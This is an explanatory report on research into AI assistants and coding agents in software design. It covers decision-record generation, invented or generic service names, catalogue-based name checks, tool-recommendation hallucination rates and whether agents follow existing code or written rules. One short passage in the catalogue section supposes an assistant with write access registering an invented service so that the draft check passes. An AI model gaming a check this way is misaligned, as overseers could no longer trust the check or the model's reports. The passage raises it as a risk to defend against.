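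Stack Overflow (2026) reports that trust in AI at work fell between the 2024 and 2025 surveys, while use grew quickly. Low trust and high use are compatible if checking AI's answers takes less time than using it saves, and the tasks people choose suggest that it often does. In 2026, 67% used AI to generate code in areas they already knew, where errors are easier to spot, but only 20% used it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot production systems, where errors can be expensive. Some developers may also use AI because their employers expect them to.

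People who use AI more also trust it more. In the 2025 survey, 49% of daily users trusted it, compared with 30% of weekly users. Regular use may build trust, perhaps because people learn which tasks suit the tool, but people who already trust AI may also use it more often.

None of these surveys or interviews varied how often an assistant was wrong or generic, so they can't show that either failure causes distrust. Wang and colleagues say their study doesn't support causal claims about the effects of using language models. The trial by Becker and colleagues used random assignment, but it compared work with and without AI tools, so it doesn't isolate the effect of errors on trust.

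To test directly how these answers change trust in system design, researchers could give several groups of developers the same project and the same assistant, planting invented services in the answers to some groups and generic proposals in the answers to others. They would then record how much each group said it trusted the assistant, which proposals it checked and which it adopted. The groups with generic proposals would also need to run the finished system for a while, because developers who don't recognise a proposal as generic have no reason to lose trust in the assistant until they have to maintain what it suggested.

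## An experiment with past decision records from 750 repositories

To test whether past decisions help a design assistant, researchers have had a model write an architecture decision record and compared it with the team's own. Unlike the Terraform experiments, these tests concern design, but most of them measure how closely the model's record matches the team's, which is easier to score than whether the decision was good.

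### Two earlier experiments

Dhar, Vaidhyanathan and Varma (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Architectural Design Decisions?*, gave models the context sections of 95 decision records from five sources and asked for the decisions. In one record, a team has to decide whether to use Python for a project involving data analysis, machine learning and web development, and it records its choice of Python in a single sentence. GPT-4 also chose Python, but added that it is readable and listed libraries such as pandas and Django. All of this is true, but it would apply to any project of that kind.

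The researchers then added two complete records to each prompt as examples, which made no consistent difference. They used the same two records for every request, so the examples showed the model what a record looks like but gave it no facts about the project in question. Fine-tuning on decision records helped small models more. It brought Flan-T5-base (248 million parameters) close to GPT-4's score, though on a test set of only 18 records.

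Dhar, Kakran and colleagues (2025) combined fine-tuning with retrieval in *DRAFT-ing Architectural Design Decisions using LLMs*, using 4,344 records. Their system, DRAFT, finds the two past records most similar to the new request and puts them in the prompt. A model fine-tuned on prompts of this form then writes the answer. The search covers records from many projects. For a decision about opening an interface to outside partners, for example, it returned two records about interfaces in unrelated systems.

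DRAFT's output resembled real records more closely than that of most other methods, but raters disagreed about whether it was better. In a blind comparison, two of the paper's authors rated 64 cases and gave DRAFT the highest average marks. A senior architect rated 14 of those cases and preferred retrieval without fine-tuning. For complete records, the architect gave that method 4.14 out of 5 for architectural correctness and no other method more than 2.14. Two junior architects saw little difference between the methods.

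The junior architects most often criticized DRAFT for leaving out the reasons for a decision. Real records are often short and leave out the reasons too, so the training that made DRAFT's output more realistic may also have made it less useful. Fourteen cases are too few to settle which method is best, and the methods didn't all use the same underlying model. Still, the disagreement is a reason to be cautious about any experiment that scores a model only by how closely its output resembles human records.

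### Writing the next record from its title

In April 2026, Gupta and colleagues published a larger experiment on which past records a model should see. They refined a dataset that Buchgeher, Schöberl and colleagues (2023) had collected for *Using Architecture Decision Records in Open Source Projects*, and used more than 4,500 records from 750 open-source repositories. They put each project's records in chronological order, gave a model the title of one record and asked it to write the rest of that record.

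The paper's sample record is titled "Use Jest as the Testing Framework" (Jest is a JavaScript testing tool). A title like this already contains the decision, so the model has to explain a choice instead of making one. If the title were "RabbitMQ for all messaging", even a model given no past records would be unlikely to recommend Kafka.

The researchers compared five conditions:

- **No history:** the model sees only the title.
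- **All earlier records:** it also sees every record the project wrote before this one.
- **First K:** it sees the project's first K records, which often set its long-term direction.
- **Last K:** it sees the K most recent records.
- **Most similar K:** it sees the K earlier records whose vectors are closest to the title's.

The researchers set K to 3 or 5 because more records had helped little in preliminary tests. They tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Qwen3-235B, GLM-4.6 and Gemma-3-4B, which is small enough to run on a local machine. Together, the models generated more than 80,000 records.

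### What the scores measure

Each score compares the generated record with the human one on a scale from 0 to 1. BLEU, which researchers developed for machine translation, measures shared sequences of words. Its standard form is

BLEU = b · (p₁ · p₂ · p₃ · p₄)^(1/4)

where pₙ is the share of n-word sequences in the generated text that also occur in the human text, and b lowers the score of a text that is too short.

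The web shop's ADR 7 contains the sentence "We will send all messages between services through RabbitMQ." If a model wrote the same sentence with "Kafka" as the last word, its BLEU score would be (8/9 · 7/8 · 6/7 · 5/6)^(1/4), or 0.86. If it wrote "RabbitMQ will carry every message that one service sends another", its score would be 0, because that sentence shares no two consecutive words with the original. BLEU would therefore score the wrong decision far higher than the correct paraphrase.

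Two other measures depend less on exact wording. ROUGE-1 counts single words that match the human record, and METEOR also counts synonyms and other forms of a word as matches.

BERTScore compares meaning. A language model called BERT gives each token a vector that depends on the surrounding text, and the program matches each token with the most similar one in the other text. Precision P is the average similarity of these matches for the generated tokens, and recall R is the average for the human ones. The usual summary is

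F1 = 2PR/(P + R).

*BERTScore* (2019) illustrates the advantage with a text that swaps cause and effect, with "B because A" in place of "A because B". BLEU penalises this only mildly if A and B are long phrases, while BERT's vectors can reflect the change. BERTScore would also rate the RabbitMQ paraphrase far above 0. It might still rate the Kafka sentence highly, because all the other words match and the two brokers appear in similar contexts.

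BERTScores are hard to interpret because they fall in a narrow range. According to release notes for the BERTScore software on PyUp, a site that tracks software packages, good and bad texts can receive very similar scores even when the measure ranks them correctly. A rise of 0.02 may therefore reflect a large or a small improvement.

### How history changed the records

The results for Gemini 2.5 Pro were:

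| Records supplied | BLEU | BERTScore (F1) | Average length (tokens) | Standard deviation of length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0193 | 0.8199 | 1,123 | 189 |
| All earlier records | 0.0755 | 0.8421 | 710 | 350 |
| First three | 0.0746 | 0.8401 | 637 | 305 |
| Last three | 0.0866 | 0.8440 | 680 | 358 |
| Three most similar | 0.0847 | 0.8438 | 674 | 359 |
| Human-written records | | | 527 | 742 |

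Gemini's BLEU score was more than four times as high with the last three records as with none. The other three models' BLEU scores were two to three times as high, and their BERTScores rose by 0.016 to 0.021. But a BLEU score of 0.0866 is still low, so even with past records the models rarely used the team's own wording.

Without history, Gemini wrote more than twice as much as the human teams. Gupta and colleagues conclude that history reduces verbosity, and three of the four models did write less when given the last three records. But Qwen3-235B's average length rose from 680 tokens to 738.

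The spread of lengths is a better sign of generic output than the average length. Without history, the standard deviation of the lengths of Gemini's records was 17% of the average, compared with 53% when it had the last three records and 141% for human records. Teams may need two sentences to record a choice of testing tool and several pages to explain a new database, but without history Gemini wrote roughly the same amount each time. Its similarity scores also stayed low and varied less without history.

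This evidence is indirect, because two records of the same length can have very different contents. The model may also have copied the length of the records it was given. A project with short records would then get short drafts, even if the model used no facts from those records.

### Why three records did as well as the full history

The last three records matched or slightly beat the full history for Gemini and GLM-4.6. For all four models, the BERTScores with three records and with the full history differed by at most 0.002. Gupta and colleagues explain this by "temporal locality", meaning that recent decisions usually set most of the constraints on the next one. Systems evolve mainly through small, local changes, so a record about caching often follows others about the same component.

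The results for the two conditions agree partly because the conditions sometimes supply the same text. When a model writes one of a project's first four records, at most three earlier records exist, so the last three records are the full history. The average project in the dataset has about six records, and most have between one and four. Up to 3,000 of the roughly 4,500 records could therefore be among the first four of their project, and the averages would understate any difference between the conditions.

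This probably isn't the whole explanation. When Gupta and colleagues plotted the scores by a record's position in its project, the lines for the full history, the last three records and the three most similar records stayed close together for later records too. However, the far end of the plot is based on few projects, since fewer than 2% of them had more than 25 records.

Another likely reason is that most earlier records are irrelevant to the next decision. Sandulu, Mesabah and Vollmer (2026), in *Premise Recovery in Software Design*, call an earlier decision a premise of a later one if reversing it would force the team to review the later one. They had two Claude models look for premises of 60 decisions among 1,529 pairs of later and earlier records. Both models identified the same 61 premises, about one per decision, and 14 decisions had no premise that both identified. Leaving out most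 of the history therefore does little harm on average, but it can do a lot of harm when the missing record is a premise.

### An old record that still applies

Suppose the web shop has 14 records and is about to write the fifteenth, on order confirmations. The latest ones concern customer logins, product images and sales tax. ADR 7, which bans new message brokers, is not among the last three records (ADRs 12 to 14), the last five (ADRs 10 to 14) or the first five.

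An assistant with one of these windows could still propose Kafka. The proposal would probably follow the team's usual format and length, which could make it harder to recognise as generic.

Sandulu and colleagues describe a real case of such a dependency in Content Publisher, an application for publishing on the British government's website. ADR 9 stores every edition of a document in the application's own database. This makes sense only because ADR 2 had chosen a local data store that synchronises with a central system, but ADR 9 never mentions ADR 2. A model writing ADR 9 from the last five records would be given ADRs 4 to 8, but not ADR 2.

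Similarity search can reach any record, however old, so it should help when a new decision depends on an old one. Gupta and colleagues give the example of a decision about authentication, which may depend more on a security decision made months ago than on recent changes to the database. Similarity search seemed better for such decisions when they looked informally at some of the output, but on average it did no better than using the last three records. The researchers say in their abstract that the difference is not statistically significant, but they report no test.

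Sandulu and colleagues directly measured how well a search finds premises. Their similarity search found 44% of the 61 premises, but only two of the 16 that the later record did not refer to. Qwen3.8-27B, a model with downloadable weights, found 85% of all premises and about two-thirds of the unmentioned ones when it read the later record alongside the title and first 300 characters of each earlier decision. With step-by-step reasoning, it found 95% of all premises and 15 of the 16 unmentioned ones, but 38% of the records it picked were wrong.

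The similarity search returned only about one record per decision. A search that returned three would find more, so it might do better in practice. It might also do worse, because it compared earlier records with the text of a finished decision, and a team starting a design may have only a title or a short request. The correct answers came from two models of the same family, which may share a bias. An independent person checked which premises the text mentions and agreed with the models on 30 of 32, but did not label the full set.

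For a small collection, the safest choice is to give the model every record. At 527 tokens each, the average for human-written records, the shop's 14 records would take about 7,400 tokens and 25 records about 13,000. Gupta and colleagues call this approach inefficient because its token use grows with the collection, but few of their projects had enough records for that to matter. A team with hundreds could have a model first read the titles and opening lines and select the decisions that might apply, as Qwen3.8-27B did.

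### Copied style and real understanding

A model's output can become more similar to a team's records because the model learns facts about the project or because it copies the headings, phrasing and length of the examples. To separate the two, researchers could supply records from a different project that uses the same template. Gupta and colleagues did not do this, but the DRAFT tests by Dhar and colleagues come close, because they retrieved examples from a pool that mixed many projects. Those tests used records from the same original dataset, and one involved writing a record from its title.

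Gemma-3-4B took part in both studies:

| Examples supplied to Gemma-3-4B | Gain in BLEU | Gain in BERTScore |
|---|---|---|
| Two similar records from a mixed pool | 0.023 | 0.008 |
| Three similar records from the same project | 0.035 | 0.016 |

The mixed pool produced about two-thirds of the BLEU gain and half of the BERTScore gain. These proportions are rough because the studies used different prompts and filters, and the mixed pool may sometimes have returned a record from the same project. They suggest that a good part of the improvement comes from giving the model examples of what a record looks like, and that a project's own past records add to it.

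The models may also have seen some of these public records in training. Gupta and colleagues argue that this would affect every condition equally, but several consecutive records can identify a project, which might help a model reproduce the next one. Including past records could therefore raise scores more for memorised projects than for others.

Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that their scores measure how closely a draft matches the human-written record, which may be flawed. Some teams write little more than a link to a wiki page, so a draft that explained the decision properly would score badly even though it would be more useful to a newcomer. The researchers also read some high-scoring and low-scoring drafts, but they did not use fixed criteria or measure how often they agreed.

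The scores also make it hard to judge the paper's claim that context matters more than model size. Without history, all four models had BERTScores between 0.815 and 0.820, although Gemini 2.5 Pro is far more capable than Gemma-3-4B. In the DRAFT tests, GPT-5 wrote complete records from their titles and scored 0.803, below Gemma's 0.814. Gemma is unlikely to be better at architecture than GPT-5, so BERTScore probably reflects very little of the quality of the reasoning.

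### Inventions that the scores would miss

None of these scores measures invented details. A false figure in a 500-word record would hardly change the scores, even if it led the team to build a much larger system than they needed.

This happened with GADR, a tool that drafts decision records from meeting transcripts and adds material from a search. In *GADR*, da Silva and Gama (2026) tested it on five project meetings. In a draft for a student team's online shooting game, the tool wrote that the network had to support 500 simultaneous connections and more than 5,000 daily users. Nobody had mentioned these numbers in the meeting. The tool had retrieved them from the record of an unrelated open-source project.

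The figures came from a real source, but they described someone else's system. Retrieval provides local context only if the documents come from the right project, and da Silva and Gama suggest that a team's own past records would be a better source. Even then, the model could carry over a number that applied only to an earlier decision.

Participants still judged the drafts clear and complete in 51 of 55 evaluations. Four senior architects listed 23 decisions from the same meetings, and the drafts covered about 18 of them. But the tool sometimes recorded an idea as an accepted decision when the team had only discussed it.

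### How rarely teams keep their records up

All these methods need records to retrieve, and most projects have few. Buchgeher and colleagues found that about half of the GitHub repositories with any decision records had one to five. They take this as a sign that many teams tried the practice without fully adopting it. Writing a record takes time up front, and most of the benefit goes to whoever maintains the system later.

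Existing records often include little about how the team reached its decision. *Architecture Decision Records* (de Santana Junior, Figueiredo and colleagues, 2026) examined 5,800 records from 921 repositories and found that teams had marked about 63% of them "accepted" or an equivalent when they created them. Some of those teams may have discussed the options elsewhere, but if the record leaves out the rejected ones, an assistant may propose them again.

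A retrieval program also needs the status line so that it can skip decisions that no longer apply. Sandulu and colleagues could not read a status in 283 of the 1,060 records they collected (27%), and they counted only 66 as superseded. Some teams may change few decisions, but others may change the system without writing a new record, which leaves the old one out of date but still marked as accepted.

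These figures come from open-source projects, and companies may keep better or worse records. Gupta and colleagues suggest that models could write the missing records after the fact. The GADR results show that this is risky without careful review. If the shop's assistant recorded a passing remark about Kafka as an accepted decision, later searches would return that record with the same authority as ADR 7.

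## Catalogues of existing services and infrastructure

Checking whether a service called "notification-service" exists requires a list of existing services, such as a catalogue. A decision record can steer an assistant away from Kafka, but it can't confirm that a service exists. Terraform's provider schema allows the same kind of check for cloud settings, but no provider publishes a list of one company's own services, so the company has to keep one itself. Developers in the Microsoft survey wanted design tools that read such catalogues.

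### A record and how an assistant reads it

The web shop's catalogue already has an entry for mail-gateway. In the same format, the entry for the service that takes orders might look like this:

```
apiVersion: backstage.io/v1alpha1
kind: Component
metadata:
  name: order-service
  description: Accepts and stores orders
spec:
  type: service
  lifecycle: production
  owner: shop-team
  dependsOn:
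    - resource:default/shop-db
    - resource:default/rabbitmq
  providesApis:
    - order-api
```

The record gives a name, an owner, an interface and two dependencies. Backstage's *ComponentEntity*, the reference page for such records, also lists optional fields for the interfaces a component uses and the components that depend on it. Each reference leads to another record, so a program can follow the links from order-service to RabbitMQ and find that mail-gateway also depends on RabbitMQ.

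Assistants can read these records through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for a language model to call outside tools. Backstage's *MCP Actions Backend* documents a plug-in that offers the catalogue's functions as MCP tools. Backstage's *Well-known Actions* lists these tools. One returns every record that matches a filter, such as all services owned by platform-team, and another returns a single record, or an error if that record doesn't exist. An administrator can also attach instructions, for example to inspect existing entries before creating new components.

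The assistant might still skip the lookup or ignore the error, so it is safer to have a separate program check the finished draft. The same plug-in can offer a tool that registers new records. An assistant with access to this tool could add an invented service to the list that the program checks against, so the assistant should have read-only access.

### Checking a draft name by name

Suppose the assistant proposes that order-service publish each order to RabbitMQ, that notification-service read it and write the message, and that mail-gateway send the e-mail. The check has four steps:

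1. Extract every service, interface and resource that the draft treats as existing.
2. Look up each name in the catalogue.
3. Flag any name that has no record.
4. For the others, compare the draft's connections with the recorded dependencies and note the owners.

| Name in the draft | Catalogue record | Result |
|---|---|---|
| order-service | Owned by shop-team, depends on RabbitMQ | Passes |
| RabbitMQ | Listed as the resource `rabbitmq` | Passes |
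| notification-service | None | Flagged |
| mail-gateway | Owned by platform-team, depends on RabbitMQ | Passes, but platform-team should hear about the extra traffic |

With this result, the assistant can drop notification-service and have order-service publish a message for mail-gateway to pick up.

A service with no record in the catalogue may still be real. Backstage's *Creating the Catalog Graph* warns that the catalogue is not an exhaustive inventory or the ultimate source of truth, and recommends maintaining the records by hand, so someone may have forgotten to register a service. A draft may also propose a new component, which can't have a record yet. The program should therefore flag an unknown name instead of deleting it, and the assistant should label any new component it proposes as new.

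Building the catalogue from code can reduce the dependence on hand-written records. *LogicLens* (Usai, Montagnini and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that reads several repositories and links their code to business concepts such as "order". Such a map can include services that nobody registered, but it can't show who owns a service if that information isn't in the code.

A program that tolerates small spelling differences when matching names would accept "mail-api-v1" when only "mail-api-v2" exists, because the two differ by one character. This mistake could easily occur, since Backstage suggests separate entries for major versions of an interface. Exact matching with a list of approved aliases avoids it.

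### Real services that don't suit the design

Suppose the company's analytics department has registered its Kafka cluster in the catalogue. A draft that sends order confirmations through this cluster would pass the name check even though it violates ADR 7, because the catalogue has no field for that decision.

*EA-Ops* (Tavakkoli, Mohsenzadegan and Kyamakya, 2026) tested automatic checks on an enterprise architecture repository, a catalogue that also covers business processes and goals. The checks did not use a language model. The researchers introduced eight kinds of fault, including references to missing items and components without an owner, in 30 trials each. The checks found all 240 faults and raised no false alarms. They took about 53 seconds to cover 50,000 items and 100,000 relationships, so size is unlikely to be an obstacle for most companies.

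Tavakkoli and colleagues then made ten changes to the model of a fictional city's permit service. The program caught the three that broke a rule, such as removing an identity service that other components still referred to. The other seven passed, including adding a payment service and marking the notification application for elimination. Either could be a bad idea, but the checks had no rule about that, and Tavakkoli and colleagues say the faults they defined don't cover all concerns about architecture quality.

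The change to the notification application also shows why a name check should read the lifecycle field. A draft that relies on a service the company plans to switch off would pass a check on names alone, because the service still exists.

The program's dependency check listed everything connected to a changed item, however indirectly. In the permit service, which has 65 items, it listed 48 or 49 for every change. A list that covers most of the system gives a reviewer little help, so checking only direct dependencies may be more useful.

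### An experiment with 6,912 calls

In the largest test of a fixed inventory, *Hallucination Mitigation in Large Language Model-Based Tool Recommendation*, Menxhiqi and Marinova (2026) asked models to recommend software for designing circuit boards, power supplies and transformers. The models were supposed to choose only from a database of 82 tools. The experiment made 6,912 calls to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, across two generations and with reasoning on or off.

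The researchers combined three measures. They put relevant database records in the prompt, added a list of all 82 names with an instruction to use no others, and required the answer in JSON, a data format with named fields. The table shows the average share of recommended names that were not in the database, for the models without reasoning:

| Measures | January 2026 models | February 2026 models |
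|---|---|---|
| None | 65.3% | 66.7% |
| Database records | 22.1% | 19.1% |
| List of names | 12.2% | 8.2% |
| JSON alone | 75.4% | 81.8% |
| Records and list | 11.0% | 8.1% |
| All three | 6.8% | 7.5% |

Across all twelve configurations, the rate fell from 59–74% to 3.3–14.9%. The plain list accounted for most of the drop. Reasoning gave no significant improvement once all three measures were in place.

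Most of the names that Menxhiqi and Marinova call hallucinations were not inventions. They classified the 197 most frequent names, which accounted for about three-quarters of the mentions outside the database. Of those mentions, 59.3% were real products missing from the database, 22.6% were inexact references to tools in it, and 18.0% were vague labels such as "Practical Tips". None was a fabricated product. Fabricated names may be more common among the rarer names, which they didn't classify, because a model is less likely to invent the same name repeatedly.

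The experiment is at least as relevant to generic answers as to invented ones. Without the database, GPT-5.2 answered one request with the well-known commercial products Altium Designer, OrCAD and Cadence Allegro. With all three measures, it recommended KiCad and two calculators from the database. Similarly, a system design assistant might recommend RabbitMQ instead of Kafka because the prompt lists only RabbitMQ.

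JSON alone may have had its effect because the format required a tool name in certain fields, so a model without a list had to put something there. An assistant whose template has a mandatory "existing service" field might invent a service for the same reason. Menxhiqi and Marinova did not test whether allowing an empty field would help.

Part of the increase may come from the measurement. In a check of 50 answers, the program that extracted tool names missed 27 names in free text but only one in JSON. It searched free text for all 82 database names, so the names it missed were mostly outside the database. This made free-text answers look better than they were and the step to JSON look worse. The same bias probably led to an underestimate of how much the full set of measures helped. For a design assistant, JSON with a catalogue has a practical advantage, because a checking program can read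 the service names from known fields.

A low rate per name can still spoil many answers. If each of n names has an independent chance e of being outside the list, the chance that an answer contains at least one such name is

1 − (1 − e)ⁿ.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 named 19 tools per answer, and 13.3% of those names were outside the database even with all three measures in place. The formula gives 93% for the share of answers with at least one such name, close to the measured 91.7%. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 the formula gives 85%, but the measured share was only 59%, which suggests that its errors clustered in fewer answers. Across all configurations the share ranged from about 25% to 96%, although the abstract gives a narrower range of 35–63%. It is therefore still worth checking every name after the model has answered.

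It is unclear how well these results apply to infrastructure. The models knew many of the circuit tools from training, whereas a company's internal service names are probably new to them. Recommending a tool is also simpler than connecting several services. The 82 tool names fit easily into a prompt, but a large company may have thousands of services. Menxhiqi and Marinova estimate that 1,000 names take about 2,500 tokens. At that ratio, 10,000 names would take about 25,000 tokens, which current models can accept, although Menxhiqi and Marinova say that 10,000 names would exceed most models' limits. Complete records with owners and dependencies would take far more tokens, so a large catalogue would still need a search step, which could miss the right service.

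### A direct test with cloud catalogues

*A Negotiation-Aware Hybrid LLM Framework for Intent Interpretation and Service Discovery* (2026) reports the closest test on infrastructure. Meflah, Brabra and Gaaloul built catalogues of 209 real offers from AWS, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud. An offer is a specific product in a specific region, such as a database with a given engine and price. They wrote or collected 70 requests and compared several ways of finding every offer that suited each one.

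In their own system, a language model turns the request into exact requirements, and an ordinary program returns each offer that meets all of them. If none does, the program reports which requirement failed, and the model suggests a small change, such as a different database engine in the same region.

| Method | Returned offers that don't exist | Returned offers that were suitable | Suitable offers found |
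|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, one prompt | 0.1% | 92.0% | 60.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, one prompt | 7.7% | 87.5% | 53.8% |
| Mistral Large, one prompt | 15.4% | 83.3% | 53.8% |
| Mistral Large with retrieval | 0.0% | 90.3% | 59.2% |
| Full system with exact matching | 0.0% | 98.5% | 84.8% |
| Full system, Mistral Large replaces the matching | 5.6% | 94.4% | 59.0% |

All the methods had access to the same catalogues, yet some models returned offers that did not exist. Retrieval and exact matching both prevented this, but exact matching found many more of the suitable offers. If a design assistant misses an offer, a team could build a service the company already has.

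Exact matching depends on how the model interprets the request. When Meflah and colleagues removed the step that completes vague requests, the system still returned no invented offers, but it found only 38.9% of the suitable ones. However, the completion step can introduce generic assumptions. For example, it turns "large memory" into 16 GB based on the model's knowledge of typical cloud setups, and the program would then return real offers that match that guess.

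The results come from a single run, and the researchers designed many requests around particular conflicts. The rates 7.7% and 15.4% recur across the methods and equal one and two cases in 13, so some differences may come from very few offers. These catalogues also list what anyone can buy from a cloud provider, not what one company already runs.

### What companies report

Tools for connecting assistants to catalogues are already in use. Backstage lists Claude, Cursor and VS Code Copilot among the assistants that can query its catalogue, and Spotify's own assistant, AiKA, has a tool that retrieves catalogue entries. Measured results are scarcer, and *Initial Steps in Integrating Large Reasoning and Action Models for Service Composition* (2025) found only a handful of studies on combining existing services with language models.

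*Reimagining Enterprise RAG for Multi-Agent Systems* (Agrawal, Das and colleagues, 2026), a detailed company report from the consultancy Cognizant, describes a system with 241 repositories and 18 services in which the same word can have different meanings. "Offer" refers to eligibility rules in the ordering service, validity rules in the product catalogue and discounts in billing. A plain similarity search could therefore return a nearly identical rule from the wrong service. Cognizant's search tool first uses a catalogue to identify the relevant service, then searches only that service's documents. If these aren't enough, it searches everything.

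An assistant built on this catalogue has analysed more than 100 production defects, and the developers responsible for each service reviewed its conclusions. Developers had found an earlier version without the catalogue too vague. But the new version also had specifications that the old one lacked, so the improvement may come from the documents as much as from how they were organised. Agrawal and colleagues were still evaluating retrieval accuracy when they published.

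In *Toward Epistemic Stability*, Freeman, Kicklighter and colleagues (2026) tested more detailed records at Trane Technologies, which makes heating and cooling equipment. The original records gave only an identifier and a reading, such as valve CHW-V-01 at 100. The researchers added the type of component, its normal range, its dependencies and the effect of a fault. GPT-5 judged the resulting diagnosis better in all 100 runs. This is weak evidence, since every run used the same question, GPT-5 also wrote the answers, and it may have preferred longer ones. Still, a model can infer little from a bare name, and probably little from a service record with no description or dependencies.

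None of these studies measures whether a company's own service catalogue leads to better designs. A direct test would give one assistant the same real design requests under four conditions: no catalogue, a catalogue it can query, the same catalogue plus a name check on the draft, and all of this plus the team's decision records. Researchers would count invented services and new services that duplicate existing ones. Engineers who know the system would judge the designs without knowing which condition produced them. In some runs, researchers would also remove a tenth of the catalogue's records to see how often the check flags a real service and how often the assistant proposes to build one that already exists.

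## An experiment on whether agents follow existing code or written rules

Many teams have no decision records or catalogue, but any team with a running system has code. The way existing code already does something is called a repository precedent. An agent solving a similar problem can follow that precedent instead of its default choice. Twist and Zhang's study of pull requests could not compare agents with and without such precedents.

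*Precedent or Intent?* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared how agents follow existing code and written rules in 5,625 trials, and also tested what happens when a new instruction contradicts the existing code. The study covers coding rather than system design, and its choices are much smaller than choosing a message broker.

### Six choices with two correct answers

The researchers built a small task manager with Flask. It had three endpoints for tasks (create, update and list) and three for projects, each in its own file. They asked agents to add another endpoint that returns a single task. The request left open how to write the task's identifier, which could be a number or text:

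```
{"id": 1}
{"id": "1"}
```

Hidden tests accepted both forms, so an agent could not fail by choosing one over the other. A separate program recorded which form the agent had used. The researchers tested six such choices:

| Choice | Default without examples | Other option |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | Number | Text |
| Field name | `project_id` | `projectId` |
| Name of a true-or-false field | `completed` | `is_completed` |
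| Response | Plain data | Data wrapped in a field called `data` |
| Missing task | Return an error directly | Raise an error for a central handler |
| Priority label | Look it up in a table | Chain of if-statements |

The four agents were Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, and GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol in Codex CLI. These models are much newer than those in most of the experiments on defaults and Terraform. The researchers ran every combination of agent, choice and condition 15 times, each time with a fresh copy of the project.

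### Defaults with and without existing code

In the first stage, the researchers deleted all six endpoint files and kept only the data model, database setup and basic structure of the application. All 360 runs passed the tests, and 359 used the default shown in the table. In the other run, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote if-statements. The agents came from two companies but had the same default for every choice.

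Zhu and colleagues note that each default is the most direct way to do the job, because it adds no conversion, wrapper or extra layer. The request gave the agents no reason to do otherwise.

In the second stage, the researchers restored the six files. When all six used the option the agents didn't favour, the agents followed them in 359 of 360 runs. For example, the agents had returned numeric identifiers in all 60 runs without precedents, but they returned them as text in all 60 runs when the existing endpoints did. They had used a lookup table for priority labels in 59 of 60 runs, but never used one when the existing code used if-statements.

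The 360 runs cover only six choices in one application, so they are better evidence of consistency than of how widely the result applies. The request in this stage also included an instruction to follow the existing code's conventions, without specifying them, which may account for some of the effect.

Two other studies help to separate the effect of the instruction from that of the code. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) varied whether the code around a task was secure. Agents tended to copy the surrounding patterns even when not asked to, and did so more when asked to follow the existing style. In *The Working Set of a Coding Agent* (Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues, 2026), existing code demonstrated the better of two practices, such as storing money in whole cents, but agents with no written standard followed it in only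 33% of 1,065 decisions. Those tasks involved ten conventions at once, so the results aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that precedent alone can be much less reliable than 359 out of 360.

### Which files the agents copied

Few real projects are as consistent as these test projects. Zhu and colleagues therefore changed one, two or all three of the task files while the project files stayed the same, and then did the reverse. The table shows how many of 60 runs used the option in the changed files, adding up the results for the four agents:

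| Choice | One task file changed | Two task files | Three task files | Three project files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifier | 13 | 49 | 60 | 0 |
| Field name | 7 | 36 | 60 | 0 |
| True-or-false field | 0 | 1 | 60 | 0 |
| Response | 0 | 4 | 47 | 0 |
| Missing task | 27 | 42 | 60 | 6 |
| Priority label | 27 | 43 | 60 | 7 |
| All choices | 74 (21%) | 175 (49%) | 347 (96%) | 13 (4%) |

(The program could not classify one of the identifier runs with a single changed file.)

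Three task files had a far greater effect than three project files. All 13 exceptions in the third column came from the two Claude models, which often returned plain data even when every task file wrapped it. The 4% for project files probably overstates their influence, because seven of those 13 runs concerned priority labels, for which the changed files used a lookup table, which agents prefer anyway.

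Zhu and colleagues checked the 45 runs in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose an identifier format while one or more project files used text. The project files were in the model's context every time, and the model discussed the difference in 22 transcripts, but it still followed the task files.

Project files had some influence when they agreed with the task files. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrapped its response in 8 of 15 runs when only the task files wrapped theirs, and in all 15 when the project files did too.

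These results don't show whether agents would follow code for other parts of a system when they have no task files, because the researchers never tested project files on their own. For example, if the web shop's stock service publishes messages to RabbitMQ and order-service has no messaging code, an agent might well copy the stock service. The results also don't show whether agents preferred the task files for their subject or their location, because the two always went together.

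The position of an example sometimes mattered more than the number of examples. The next table shows the number of runs, out of 15, that used the option in the changed files:

| Changed task files | GPT-6 Sol, identifier | Claude Sonnet 4.6, field name |
|---|---|---|
| Create | 0 | 0 |
| Update | 0 | 0 |
| List | 0 | 11 |
| Create and update | 0 | 0 |
| Create and list | 8 | 11 |
| Update and list | 15 | 9 |

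When two files were changed, GPT-6 Sol's use of text identifiers ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on which two. One example in the list file affected Claude Sonnet 4.6 more than two examples elsewhere did. Placement had no detectable effect on Claude Opus 4.8's choice of identifier format.

The study doesn't explain why the list file mattered so much. One plausible reason is that the list endpoint and the new endpoint both read tasks and return them, while the other two endpoints change tasks. An agent may look for the code that does the most similar job and copy it.

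This would matter to a team partway through replacing an old convention. In this application, a team could have converted two of the three task files and still received the old identifier format from GPT-6 Sol every time if the unconverted file was the list file.

### A written rule against the code

In the third stage, all six endpoints used one option and the researchers wanted the other. They tested identifiers and response wrappers with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-6 Sol under four conditions. The request contained no guidance about the choice, a written rule, a short code example of the desired form, or both the rule and the example. For identifiers, the rule asked for text and added, "This instruction takes precedence over the ID representations used by existing handlers." The code example did not mention priority.

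A run counted as a success only if the code passed the tests and used the desired option:

| Agent and choice | No guidance | Written rule | Code example | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, identifier | 0 | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| GPT-6 Sol, identifier | 0 | 14 | 15 | 15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, response | 0 | 15 | 8 | 15 |
| GPT-6 Sol, response | 0 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Total, of 60 | 0 | 59 | 38 | 60 |

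The rule's advantage in the totals came entirely from Claude Sonnet 4.6, as GPT-6 Sol did slightly better with an example than with a rule. A written rule is still the safer choice for a team whose developers use different agents, or whose agent may change with the next update.

The rule also differed from the example in two ways, since it was in prose rather than code and it alone stated its priority. Zhu and colleagues did not test a rule without a stated priority or an example with one, so the experiment can't show how much stating the priority contributed.

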